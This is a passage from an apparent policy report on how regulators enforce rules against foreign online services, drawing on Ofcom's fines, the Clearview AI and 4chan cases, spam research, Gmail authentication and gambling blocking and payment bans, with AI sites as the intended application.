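| Kick Online Entertainment | £830,000 | Added age checks | No |
| Adult site fined in July 2026 | £630,000 | Blocked British users | No |
| Adult site fined in September 2026 | £730,000 | Added age checks | No |
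| AVS Group | £1.05 million | Had not answered Ofcom's emails when fined | No |
| 4chan | £520,000 in 2026 | Refused to comply | No |

Most of these changes came before the final fine, so the fine cannot have caused them. Antoniou, of the University of Essex, notes that Kick Online added age checks after Ofcom's provisional decision. Ofcom reported that the adult site fined in July had already blocked British users. When it announced the September fine, Ofcom reported in the headline that the site was deploying age checks. The companies may have expected a bigger fine, feared that a court would block their sites, or decided that British users weren't worth the trouble. Not every company even replies to an investigation. Muffett, a blogger, quotes a BBC report that AVS Group had ignored every email from Ofcom since July 2025.

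Unpaid fines still weaken deterrence, because a site can break the rule until Ofcom writes to it, then geoblock Britain and ignore the fine. Ofcom can ask a court for a business disruption measure only while the breach continues. Such a measure makes payment, advertising or internet companies withdraw from a service or block it. Ofcom has asked Parliament to let it seek one for non-payment alone. If a site earns £30,000 a month from British users and Ofcom takes ten months to act, the site leaves with £300,000. Other sites can see that it never paid the fine, so they may not have much reason to comply before Ofcom investigates them.

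Of these cases, Itai Tech's comes closest to enforcing a rule on AI behavior. The company ignored a request for information in June 2025 but answered it after Ofcom's provisional decision in September. It also blocked British users, which Ofcom took into account when it set the fine in November. But Ofcom fined the company for lacking age checks and replying late, not for making fake nudes. The block does not stop people abroad, or British users with a virtual private network, from uploading photographs of women in Britain.

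### The Clearview AI cases

European data protection authorities had already faced the same difficulty with Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photos of faces from the web and sells police a tool for searching them. Clearview has no office in Europe and doesn't need customers there.

In 2022 Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete the data it held on people in Italy. Three years later, Guido Scorza, one of the authority's commissioners, said that Clearview had neither paid nor deleted the data. IAPP reported that the company had "disappeared" and never responded when the authority notified it of the decision. Scorza blamed the lack of any international agreement under which Italy could enforce its decision against an American company.

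The Dutch authority imposed a larger fine, €30.5 million, in 2024, and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the breaches continued. Clearview called the decision unenforceable. It missed the deadline to object and so lost its right to appeal, but it does not appear to have paid. The authority then said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. That might work better, since directors may want to travel to Europe.

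Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the scope of the law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction, because the law could cover a private company serving foreign governments and Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. It sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal, so more than three years after the fine the regulator still had no final right to the money. Even if it wins the rest of the case, it will still have to collect a British fine from a company in New York.

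In the United States, people whose photographs Clearview had used were more successful. In 2025, a judge approved a privacy settlement that gave them a 23% stake in the company.

Italy had a similar problem with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The authority ordered the service blocked in Italy in early 2025, but Scorza said it could do little more once the company denied that EU data protection law applied to it.

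### 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom

Some American companies have taken the dispute to court themselves. 4chan is an American message board with no staff or servers abroad. In April 2025, Ofcom asked 4chan for the assessment of illegal content risks that the Online Safety Act requires. 4chan did not provide it, and in August Ofcom proposed a fine of £20,000 plus £100 a day for up to 60 days.

4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington later that month. They claimed that Ofcom's threats and fines were foreign judgments that would restrict speech under American law, according to Court Watch's *4chan and Kiwi Farms sue the UK over its age verification law*. They also argued that Ofcom should have sent its demands through the treaty on legal assistance between the two countries instead of by email, and that Section 230, an American law, protected them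 from liability for what users post, according to Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*. While the case was pending, Ofcom imposed a further £520,000 in penalties on 4chan.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit on 15 September 2026 without deciding whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He held that Ofcom was immune because it was part of a foreign state. He objected that the companies wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Reason, 2026, *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court*).

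But the judge also noted that Ofcom would probably have to come to an American court to collect, and that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. In *Matusevitch v Telnikoff* (1995), an American court rejected a British libel judgment for that reason. The judge added that American courts need not enforce foreign penal judgments even if they are constitutional. These remarks are not binding, because he did not need them to decide the case. Still, Ofcom has little reason to test them, since a defeat would give other American sites a precedent to cite.

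Byrne, who represents 4chan, says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four have refused, all of them his clients. The others may not have complied, but open refusal seems rare. Two of the most defiant companies still did much of what Ofcom wanted. Kiwi Farms blocked British users, and Ofcom suspended its inquiry. An American suicide forum also blocked British users, but Byrne wrote on its behalf that it will not pay its fine unless Ofcom takes the matter to an American court.

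### Shield laws and visa bans

American legislators have protected speakers from foreign judgments before. New York passed a law in 2008 after a Saudi businessman won a libel judgment in London against an American author, and other states followed. Congress passed the SPEECH Act in 2010. It bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as the First Amendment does, or the speaker would have lost under American law too. The act does not cover regulators' fines.

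Two federal bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans targeted by foreign regulators sue them in federal court, which 4chan could not do. Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act, explains that either bill would remove the regulators' immunity. Both bills were before Congress in October 2026 and will lapse unless it passes them by early January. Wyoming legislators also took up a state version of the GRANITE Act in 2026. A British court would probably refuse to enforce damages awarded under such a law, so an American who won would have the same trouble collecting abroad that Ofcom has.

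Europe has shield laws too. Since 1980, Britain has barred its courts from enforcing foreign awards of multiple damages, largely in response to American antitrust cases. Since 1996, the EU has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

The US government has also put pressure on individuals. In May 2025 it announced visa restrictions for foreign officials involved in censoring Americans. That December, the US barred five Europeans from entering the country, less than three weeks after the European Commission fined X. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's Digital Services Act, and the others led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Fines still stand after a visa ban, but people who work on enforcement risk being barred from the US.

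### The argument over free speech

The argument for resisting foreign orders is that American sites publish speech that is lawful where they operate, while the officials who want to restrict it answer to voters in another country. If 4chan has to obey British law because people in Britain read it, the same reasoning seems to apply to Russian law. A site that obeyed every government whose citizens could visit it would end up following the strictest rules anywhere.

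Ofcom replies that companies in every industry must follow British law when they serve people in Britain. 4chan had told advertisers that about 7% of its users were British, making Britain its second-largest national audience. In court, Ofcom also argued that the companies could appeal in Britain and that American judges should respect another country's legal process. Ofcom has no power to shut down a site worldwide.

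The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Byrne accepts that Britain has the right to block 4chan through its own internet providers but denies that it can make an American company help, so the dispute is mainly about who should have to keep the content out. Ofcom's demand looks modest because geoblocking one country is inexpensive for a site. But a volunteer-run forum could struggle to track the rules of a hundred countries.

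The free-speech objection is also stronger against some rules than others. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages, so an American judge might not object to Britain's version. Publishing sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent has been a federal crime since 2025. Labelling rules are more doubtful, because the First Amendment limits laws that compel speech, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

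The rule against collecting foreign penalties applies whatever content the fine was for, so an American court would probably refuse to collect a British fine even from a nudify service. Where both countries forbid the same conduct, Ofcom may do better by giving its evidence to an American agency, which can act against the company under American law.

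## Evidence from spam: laws, filters, hosts and banks

Governments have been trying to stop unwanted commercial email for more than twenty years. Most spammers, like the operators of many small AI sites, are the small, mobile actors that Swire called mice. Researchers know a lot about how spammers make money because they have bought spammers' goods and taken over part of a spam network.

### Spam laws

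The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets companies send advertising email without asking first, as long as they identify themselves truthfully, give a postal address and stop when a recipient opts out. Canada's anti-spam law, most of which took effect in 2014, generally requires consent in advance. It covers messages opened in Canada even if the sender is abroad, and a company that breaks it can face a penalty of up to C$10 million.

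These laws can work against a company that regulators can identify and locate. In 2015, for example, Canada's regulator announced a C$1.1 million penalty against Compu-Finder, a training company in Quebec, though it later cut the sum to C$200,000. The laws were less of a threat to professional spammers. In a 2008 University of Illinois interview, the university's campus privacy and security chief said that much spam already violated CAN-SPAM, but that the volume of traffic overwhelmed law enforcement. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives an estimate of 120 billion spam messages a day at that time. The act clearly hadn't stopped spammers, though there might have been even more spam without it.

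Officials did better when they could find somebody a court could reach. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of the spam business by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, gives one example. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission got a court to freeze the assets of an international network that sold pills by email. One of its leaders was a New Zealander living in Australia. An American court ordered him to pay about $15 million, and New Zealand's authorities won a much smaller penalty under their own spam law, which avoided the problem of collecting an American one.

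### The spam chain

By 2010 most spammers only did the advertising. An organisation called an affiliate programme ran the online shop, arranged payment and delivery, and paid the spammer a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale.

Levchenko and colleagues followed one order from start to finish. On 27 October 2010 a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) delivered an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a Russian domain name registered nine days earlier. A computer in China directed visitors to the site, and one in Brazil served the shop's pages. The payment page came from Turkey, and the bank that took the money was in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the order arrived from Chennai, India. The affiliate programme behind the shop was based in Russia.

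The seller needed all these services, so losing any one of them would have stopped the sale. But some were much easier to replace than others, as these figures from 2010 and 2011 show.

| Link | Choice of suppliers | Cost or time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars, the companies that sell domain names | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web host | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | From about $30 a month, or $5 per 1,000 hijacked computers in Asia |
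| Acquiring bank | 13 banks in the test purchases | Days or weeks, plus set-up fees |
| Supplier of the goods | 13 suppliers in the test purchases, probably many more elsewhere | Probably low |

Concentration alone does not make a link vulnerable. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains. But when registrars suspended domains in earlier campaigns, spammers quickly bought new ones elsewhere.

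### What a spam email earns

A spam campaign is profitable if the chance that an email leads to a sale, multiplied by the profit on that sale, exceeds the cost of sending the email. The chance of a sale was the hardest part to measure, since spammers do not publish their results. Kanich and colleagues measured it by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. They ran eight infected computers that relayed instructions from Storm's operators to other infected machines. They changed the links in some of the spam Storm was already sending, so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of a spammer's pharmacy site, which recorded attempts to buy but took no card details.

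Over 26 days, Storm sent about 348 million of the altered pharmacy emails. Fewer than a quarter reached recipients' mail programs, according to Virus Bulletin's *Riders on a Storm* (2008). InternetNews' *Spam Not So Profitable?* reports 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, or about one attempted purchase for every 12.5 million emails sent.

The average order was close to $100, so the emails would have brought in about $2,700, or roughly $8 per million sent. A spammer on a 50% commission would have kept $4 of that. Renting a botnet cost a little under $80 per million emails, so this campaign could have made money only if the spammers ran their own. The researchers estimated that all of Storm's pharmacy spam might have brought in about $3.5 million a year in sales. They warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and a different product could easily do better. Still,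 a business with such thin margins might not survive losing even part of its sales.

### Filters and the McColo shutdown

Filters work without the sender's cooperation, and they block most spam for most people. But spammers adapted. When email providers began to block the addresses that sent spam, spammers moved to botnets, which send from thousands of ordinary people's computers. When filters began to recognise the wording, spammers varied each message and sent more of them. Sending an extra million emails cost a botnet's owner very little, while email providers had to pay for the filtering.

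Another approach was to cut off the computers that controlled the botnets. McColo, a hosting company in California, had customers who ran fake pharmacies and botnets, and complaints had achieved nothing. On 11 November 2008, its two internet suppliers disconnected it after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Six major botnets lost contact with their operators.

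Spam fell at once, to as little as a third of its earlier volume by some estimates. Microsoft's *Major spam operation goes offline, spam plummets* reports a 40% drop in incoming mail in one day. But Microsoft delivered about as much mail to its users as before, presumably because its filters had already caught most of the missing spam. At a British internet provider, Clayton found that blocklists of known spam addresses caught a smaller share of spam than before, so the botnets that remained were better at avoiding them.

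The fall in spam lasted about four months. Google's figures showed spam back at its old volume by the second half of March 2009 (Hines, 2009, *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking*). The programmers of one botnet, Srizbi, had prepared for losing a host by giving its infected computers instructions for contacting other servers, according to American Banker's *Spam Takes a Holiday With Host Takedown*. Two of the other botnets that McColo had hosted, Rustock and Mega-D, were still sending spam in autumn 2010, even though Mega-D had been through a second takedown in November 2009. Quarterman and Whinston, in *FireEye's Ozdok Botnet Takedown In Spam Blocklists and Volume*, found only a slight dip in the number of blocklisted addresses on one network after that second takedown.

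Cancelling two contracts greatly reduced spam for four months, a good result for so little effort. But the computers were still infected, and the spammers who controlled them still had products to advertise, so they needed only new servers to resume business.

### Why banks were harder to replace

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which part of their business spammers would find hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam and used software to visit the sites. They focused on drugs and herbal remedies, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software, and identified 45 affiliate programmes or shop brands behind the sites.

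The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card, and the company that issued the cards told them which bank had requested the money. For legal and ethical reasons, they limited remedies to non-prescription ones and software to programs they already had a licence to use. Of the 120 payments, 76 were authorised and 56 went through in full. All but seven of the paid orders arrived.

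The 76 authorised payments went to 13 banks. The researchers assumed that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, and their purchases almost always confirmed this. They weighted each programme by the amount of spam advertising it. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. The 95% is a share of advertising rather than sales, so a programme that sent few emails but sold a lot would count for too little.

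A card payment involves five parties. Suppose a man in Ohio buys $100 of pills from one of these shops. The shop sends his card number to its acquiring bank, which provides the shop's account for taking card payments. That bank sends a request through a card network, such as Visa, to the bank that issued the card. If the issuing bank approves, it reserves the $100 and usually transfers it within a day or so.

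The acquiring bank takes a risk by accepting such a merchant. If the man disputes the payment months later and the shop has vanished, the bank has to refund him. Many banks therefore refuse high-risk merchants. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that banks willing to serve them may charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. These banks also commonly hold back another 10% of revenue for three to six months, and the merchant can lose this money if the bank closes the account.

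An American court cannot easily give orders directly to a bank in Baku, but the card networks can put pressure on it. The bank has a contract with Visa, which can fine it or expel it from the network, and without Visa or Mastercard it could not take payments from most Western customers.

Opening a new account with a bank also took days or weeks, and the researchers found no intermediary that would provide one in less than five days. They kept buying from the main programmes for another four months. Many of the sellers changed banks during that time, but the researchers saw only one bank that they had not seen before.

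The researchers suggested that American card issuers could refuse payments to the few banks that served spammers, at least for some types of goods. Test purchases could keep the list of banks up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts. Asking the banks to drop these merchants seemed less promising, because the sales were not clearly illegal in the countries where the banks operated.

### What happened when brand owners complained

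The card networks soon tried something similar, acting on complaints about individual merchants. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines. Banks that signed up new high-risk online merchants now needed $100 million in equity capital. Brand owners and payment companies had also agreed on a faster complaints process in talks that involved the White House. A brand owner could buy a counterfeit product and send the evidence to the card network. The network then identified the acquiring bank and told it to fix the problem or face a fine.

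McCoy and colleagues could study the effects because they were already making test purchases. Over two years, they and their earlier team attempted 676 orders from 25 drug programmes and 15 sellers of counterfeit software, and 429 were authorised. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant's account disappeared within 30 days.

The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a seller whose old account was no longer in use. Some of these accounts had received complaints, and others had closed for other reasons.

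| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, after a complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, after a complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another account at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| An account at another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Drug sellers mostly responded to complaints by switching banks. A seller that lost an account after a complaint usually had to leave its bank, but it was no more likely to stop taking the researchers' cards altogether. PharmCash, for example, had accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia. After losing both to complaints, it opened another at each bank, lost those too, and moved to two banks in China. Such moves were expensive, because the seller lost sales while it looked for a new bank and might also forfeit the money its old bank had held back,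 which could exceed $1 million.

The software sellers did worse. From November 2011 a large software company complained about all the programmes that sold counterfeits and pursued each new account those programmes opened. A bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" ("OEM" was the trade's name for cut-price copies).

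That was an exaggeration, because two programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. Only a brand's owner could complain about copies of it, and the other owners had not organised. The software result is also based on only 16 accounts, and some sellers may have refused the researchers' orders because they recognised them as test buyers.

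Sellers tried to recognise them. Fourteen drug programmes phoned customers to check their orders, and others asked for a photograph of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks drove away real customers too. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through after his programme began asking new customers for photo ID.

Other sellers hid what they were selling. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 almost 90% of the drug sales had the correct one. By the last two months of the study, close to 70% had a false code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental company. These arrangements broke the card networks' rules, so a bank could close the account even if no brand owner had complained. Some sellers offered PayPal, Bitcoin, bank transfers or cash on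 delivery instead of card payments, but PayPal and Bitcoin were unsuccessful in the software trade.

The purchases end in mid-2012, so they do not show whether the software sellers recovered later. Most of the drug sellers were still in business at that point. Google (2015) nevertheless listed the disruption of payments for illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software among its academic partners' successes. In the deterrence condition, the complaints raised q, the chance of a cut-off, and required only a few test purchases at tens of dollars each. They did less to raise L, the profit a seller lost, unless somebody kept complaining about each new account. The software company had a commercial reason to keep complaining. A regulator seeking the same result would need a budget for repeated test purchases. The stricter rules probably also led to higher fees and more refusals for lawful online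 pharmacies.

### Refusing unauthenticated mail

Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove which domain their email comes from. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Senders need three kinds of record:

- SPF lists the servers that may send email for a domain.
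- DKIM adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC tells receiving servers what to do with messages that appear to come from the domain but fail these checks.

The domain in the visible "From" address must also match the one that SPF or DKIM has verified. Marketing emails need a one-click way to unsubscribe, and fewer than 0.3% of recipients should report the sender's messages as spam.

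If a message fails the SPF, DKIM or matching requirements, Gmail can delay it, reject it or put it in the spam folder. Google applied the rules gradually at first and began rejecting more mail in November 2025, though Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes that the requirements had not changed. A sender with no DMARC record or one-click unsubscribe only loses access to Google's help with delivery problems.

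Google controls its own servers, so it can refuse a message from Lagos as easily as one from Chicago, without knowing who the sender is or asking another government for help. A company that wants to reach Gmail users has to set up authentication at its own expense, wherever it is. Many lawful businesses were slow to do so. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported an email security company's finding that 33% of publicly listed companies were not ready a month before the deadline.

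Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%, according to Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If both figures cover the same period, about 140 billion still arrived. Google also reported that 50% more bulk senders had begun to follow good security practice. An earlier, weaker authentication rule had already cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

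These figures do not measure spam, because many unauthenticated messages are harmless and a spammer can buy a domain for a dollar and authenticate it properly. Authentication makes it harder to pose as somebody else, and it gives Google a verified domain to block when people complain.

Senders evidently responded to the threat of having their mail refused, but most seem to have done little more than the rules required. A domain's owner can set DMARC to reject forged messages or only to monitor them, and Google and Yahoo accept either setting. Valimail (2026), which sells authentication services, reports that 78% of domains now have a DMARC record but only 42% tell receivers to act on failures, up from 35% a year earlier. dmarcian, a company in the same business, found that the vast majority of domains that adopted DMARC because of the 2024 rules had stayed on the monitoring setting.

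### Where payment pressure does not reach

The evidence on banks concerns goods that people knowingly bought by card, but much spam makes money in other ways. In a stock scam, the spammer buys cheap shares, sends out millions of emails praising them and sells when the price rises, so no customer pays him. Two of the three Storm campaigns that Kanich and colleagues studied spread malicious software. According to the research group's own summary, CCIED's *Spamalytics*, one of these infected a computer for every 178,000 emails, a far higher success rate than the pharmacy campaign's, and no bank was involved.

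A fraudster who persuades a victim to make a bank transfer, buy gift cards or send cryptocurrency does not need a merchant account either. The software sellers' failure with Bitcoin in 2012 is a poor guide to the present, because few of their customers would have owned any then and many more people do now.

Complaints also required someone with the right and the motive to make them. A company that sells software will pay to track down counterfeits, but a teenager whose classmates have made a fake nude of her has no trademark and no budget for test purchases. She would need a regulator, or a card network acting under its own rules, to pursue the site for her.

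An AI site that sells subscriptions by card depends on an acquiring bank much as the pill sellers did, but hobbyists and propagandists have no sales for a bank to cut off. The closest parallel to a control on their content is Gmail's refusal of unauthenticated mail, which works whether or not the sender is trying to make money.

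## Evidence from gambling: blocking, payment bans and advertising rules

Unlike a spammer's pharmacy, which had to post a parcel to each customer, an offshore casino sends only data. It usually holds a licence somewhere, such as Malta or Curaçao, and breaks no law there when it takes bets from a country where it is unlicensed. Many AI services are in a similar position. A companion chatbot, for example, may be lawful where its developer works but unlawful where a teenager uses it. Governments have spent about 25 years trying to keep out foreign gambling sites with blocking orders, payment bans and limits on advertising.

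Gambling is a close but imperfect comparison because it always involves money, whereas a chatbot or image generator can be free. Gamblers in most of these countries can also switch to a legal site, but customers of a banned nudify service have no licensed alternative.

### How access blocking works

Access blocking means ordering internet providers to stop their customers from reaching a site. Suppose a woman in Oslo types in a foreign casino's domain name. Her computer first looks up the site's numerical IP address on a domain name system (DNS) server, which her internet provider normally runs. It then connects to the machine at that address and requests a particular page, which has its own URL. The provider can interfere at each step.

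| Method | What the provider does | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| DNS | Gives a false answer, or none, when a customer looks up the site's name | Customers can use another DNS server or a virtual private network (VPN); the operator can register a new name |
| IP address | Refuses to connect customers to the site's numerical address | Lawful sites may share the address; the operator can move to another |
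| URL | Inspects traffic and stops requests for listed pages | Expensive and intrusive; encryption usually hides which page a customer wants |

DNS blocking is the cheapest method, and regulators use it widely. It also lets the provider send customers to a page that explains why the site is unavailable and lists the legal alternatives.

Any blocking method depends on an accurate list and on providers that apply it. When researchers tested Greek networks in 2015, providers blocked between 22% and 100% of the listed addresses. The Greek regulator updated its list by hand and sent it to providers as a PDF. The list included expired addresses, duplicates and three sites unrelated to gambling. In Cyprus, the list grew from 95 entries in February 2013 to 2,563 in April 2017. Tests there also found that people could still open some listed sites.

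Those tests in Greece and Cyprus were the only technical evaluations found by a 2023 review of the research. The reviewers searched four databases and included 14 publications, half of them descriptions of a single country's policy. They screened only the first 50 results from each large database, so they may have missed some work. None of the 14 publications evaluated payment blocking, although almost a third of European countries had adopted it. Evaluations still seem to be lacking. Focus Gaming News' *Norway takes feedback on national problem gambling strategy* mentions a call for research into the effects of DNS blocking in Norway. Most of the evidence therefore comes from regulators, who have an interest in showing that their measures work.

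### Blocks and withdrawals in Australia

Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, began enforcing stricter rules on foreign gambling sites in 2017 and first asked internet providers to block some in November 2019. It regularly publishes two running totals. The 2019 figure below comes from iTnews' *ACMA to force ISPs to block illegal offshore gambling sites*. The others come from ACMA publications, including its 2025 and 2026 updates, both titled *Latest illegal online gambling websites blocked*.

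| Date | Sites blocked since November 2019 | Services withdrawn since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0 | More than 65 |
| May 2022 | 481 | Over 160 |
| November 2025 | 1,369 | Around 220 |
| July 2026 | 1,774 | Over 230 |

More than 65 companies left before ACMA had blocked anything. At that stage it was writing to regulators in the companies' home countries and working with Australia's Department of Home Affairs. A company licensed in Malta has reason to worry about a complaint to the Maltese regulator.

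Blocks then grew far faster than withdrawals. Up to May 2022, ACMA blocked about five sites for each further service that withdrew. It blocked about 18 per withdrawal over the next four years, and roughly 40 in the eight months to July 2026. The operators with most to lose probably left early, and those that remain can cheaply replace a blocked domain name. ACMA has also become quicker at blocking, which would raise the ratio even if operators behaved as before.

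The two columns also count different things. One operator may run dozens of sites, and the blocked sites include affiliates, which don't take bets but earn commission by sending players to casinos. Neither column measures how much people gamble. A service that withdraws may have had a hundred Australian customers or a hundred thousand, and they may all have moved to another illegal site. The Swedish Gambling Authority tries to measure the gambling itself, using a survey and web traffic. Its *Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024* (2025) estimates that licensed companies had 85% of the competitive market that year, compared with 86% in 2023. Unlike a running total of blocks, an estimate like this can show that the situation is getting worse.

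ACMA would rather have a site removed than blocked. If the domain name's registrar takes it down, a VPN doesn't help users reach the site, and ACMA saves the cost of a blocking request. ACMA has also put pressure on the specialist software companies that commonly license games to casinos. It wrote to 63 whose games appeared on a site run by one persistent offender (ACMA, 2025). A little over half acted: 27 promised to comply and took steps to keep their games out of Australia, and another seven removed or geoblocked their games on the site. Many of them held licences in other countries, so they had a reason to avoid trouble, which the casino did not. A small AI app that rents its model from a large developer depends on that developer much as a casino depends on its game suppliers.

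### Nine months to request a block in Denmark

Late blocking does little harm to an operator. *The Danish Gambling Authority's efforts regarding online gambling for money* (2025), a report by Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, covers how the regulator dealt with illegal sites from 2020 to 2024. The regulator identified 425 of them, and an average of 9.2 months passed between finding a site and asking an internet provider to block it.

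The block took even longer, because Danish providers usually refuse to act without a court order. The auditors also found 24 sites that had complied for a while and then returned to illegal gambling without the regulator noticing. According to SoloAzar's *Danish Authority Enhances Enforcement Against Illegal Gambling in 2025* (2026), the regulator has since reported progress on blocking and closer work with telecoms companies.

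Some of this delay is useful because a court can catch mistakes like the three harmless sites on the Greek list. Court review also protects lawful speech, which matters more for chatbots than for gambling sites. In 2018, a Québec court struck down a provincial law on blocking gambling sites. But much of the Danish delay came before any judge was involved.

### Norway's payment ban

Norway reserves most gambling for two companies, the state-owned Norsk Tipping and the horse-racing operator Norsk Rikstoto. Since 2010 it has banned banks and payment companies from handling payments to unlicensed gambling sites, and in January 2025 it added DNS blocking.

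A foreign site can avoid a block by not targeting Norwegians. The Norwegian Gambling Authority (Lotteritilsynet) looks for signs of targeting such as Norwegian text, prices in kroner, the country's telephone code and attempts to get around the payment ban. Switching the site to English is not enough. Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) reports that officials checked 661 sites by hand and warned more than 306. About a quarter of those warned (72 sites) geoblocked Norway or otherwise complied after the warning alone, and internet providers had to block 238.

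Lotteritilsynet thinks the payment ban has probably done more than any other measure to move players to the two legal companies. Many payment firms and gambling companies left Norway because of it, including most of the largest foreign brands. Some players said they switched to using only Norsk Tipping after learning from a refused payment or a blocked page that the other sites had no licence.

Norway does at least measure gambling, but its figures disagree.

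| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who gambled on foreign sites (quarterly survey) | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| People aged 15 and over who did so (half-yearly survey) | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Online casino players whose last game was on a foreign site | 10% | 10% |
| Estimated revenue of foreign sites | About 1.3 billion kroner | About 1.9 billion kroner |
| First-time helpline calls mainly about online casinos | 281 | 422 |

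The fall in the quarterly survey, which questioned 4,141 people, is statistically significant. The half-yearly survey, about half the size, showed little change. Norsk Tipping's survey of 8,864 people was also broadly stable, with 6.2% saying they had used a foreign site in the past year. The regulator changed its sources for the revenue estimate, so it does not conclude that the foreign market grew. But it was uneasy about the helpline calls, because 273 of the 422 about online casinos concerned foreign operators only. Blocks may put off casual players while the heaviest gamblers get round them, which would fit with fewer players and more calls.

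The longer trend looks better for the regulator. Among people who had played casino games online, the share who last did so on a foreign site fell from 44% in 2022 to 18% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. But the survey switched from telephone interviews to a web panel in 2023, the year of the largest drop. Foreign companies' share of the games in which they compete with the state also fell, from a third in 2023 to a quarter in 2024, according to Lotteritilsynet's *Norske pengespel 2024* (2025).

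If that decline was real, it came before DNS blocking, so the blocks can't have caused it. The payment ban might have, though it had been in force for more than a decade by then. Another possible cause is Norsk Tipping's online casino, which had just over 200,000 players around 2020 and 400,000 in 2025. Norway made foreign casinos harder to use while the state offered a convenient substitute, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

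Australia will soon provide another test. From 1 January 2027, banks, digital wallets and other payment companies must take reasonably practicable steps to stop payments to illegal gambling sites (Evans, 2026, *Australia introduces new guidance to cut off payments to illegal gambling sites*). Illegal sites there have increasingly taken deposits through PayID, a payment system that exists only in Australia, so the money was passing through Australian bank accounts. The law deliberately prescribes no method, according to the Australian Government's *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026 Bill overview* (2026). It covers accounts that other people hold on a casino's behalf, but not payments back to players, since those are probably winnings. ACMA may also give banks the account details it finds in its investigations.

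### The American payment law of 2006

The United States had tried to cut off payments much earlier. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act made it a crime for a gambling business to accept card payments, transfers or cheques for unlawful online bets. It also required federal regulators to write rules for banks. Congress passed it on 30 September 2006, attached to a port security bill, and the president signed it on 13 October.

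The law surprised the industry and applied to every foreign operator at once, so it works as a rough natural experiment. PartyGaming, listed on the London Stock Exchange, did about 75% of its business in the United States, according to IR Impact's *Boom to Bust* (2007). It announced its departure before the president signed the bill, and its shares lost 58% of their value in a day. Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S* reports that every other listed gambling company followed. PokerStars and Full Tilt, two large, privately owned poker companies, kept taking American bets.

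The companies that left in October 2006 did so before the payment-blocking rules existed. Regulators took two years to write the rules, and banks did not have to comply until June 2010. The early departures are therefore evidence about the effect of a criminal law, although people often cite the act as a success or failure of payment blocking.

Stock market listing explains much of the difference. A listed company publishes its revenue and names its directors, and investors could hardly accept one that earned most of its money from what Congress had just called a crime. Directors also risked arrest, as officers had arrested senior figures from two London-listed companies, BetOnSports and Sportingbet, while they travelled through the United States earlier that year.

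But Rose (2006), a law professor who follows the industry, noted that many private operators were leaving too. He found the rush puzzling because he thought the act should add little to an operator's legal worries. Listed companies also differed from private ones in other ways. Several, for instance, had large businesses outside the United States to protect and hoped for licences there one day. The comparison cannot separate the effect of listing from these other reasons for caution.

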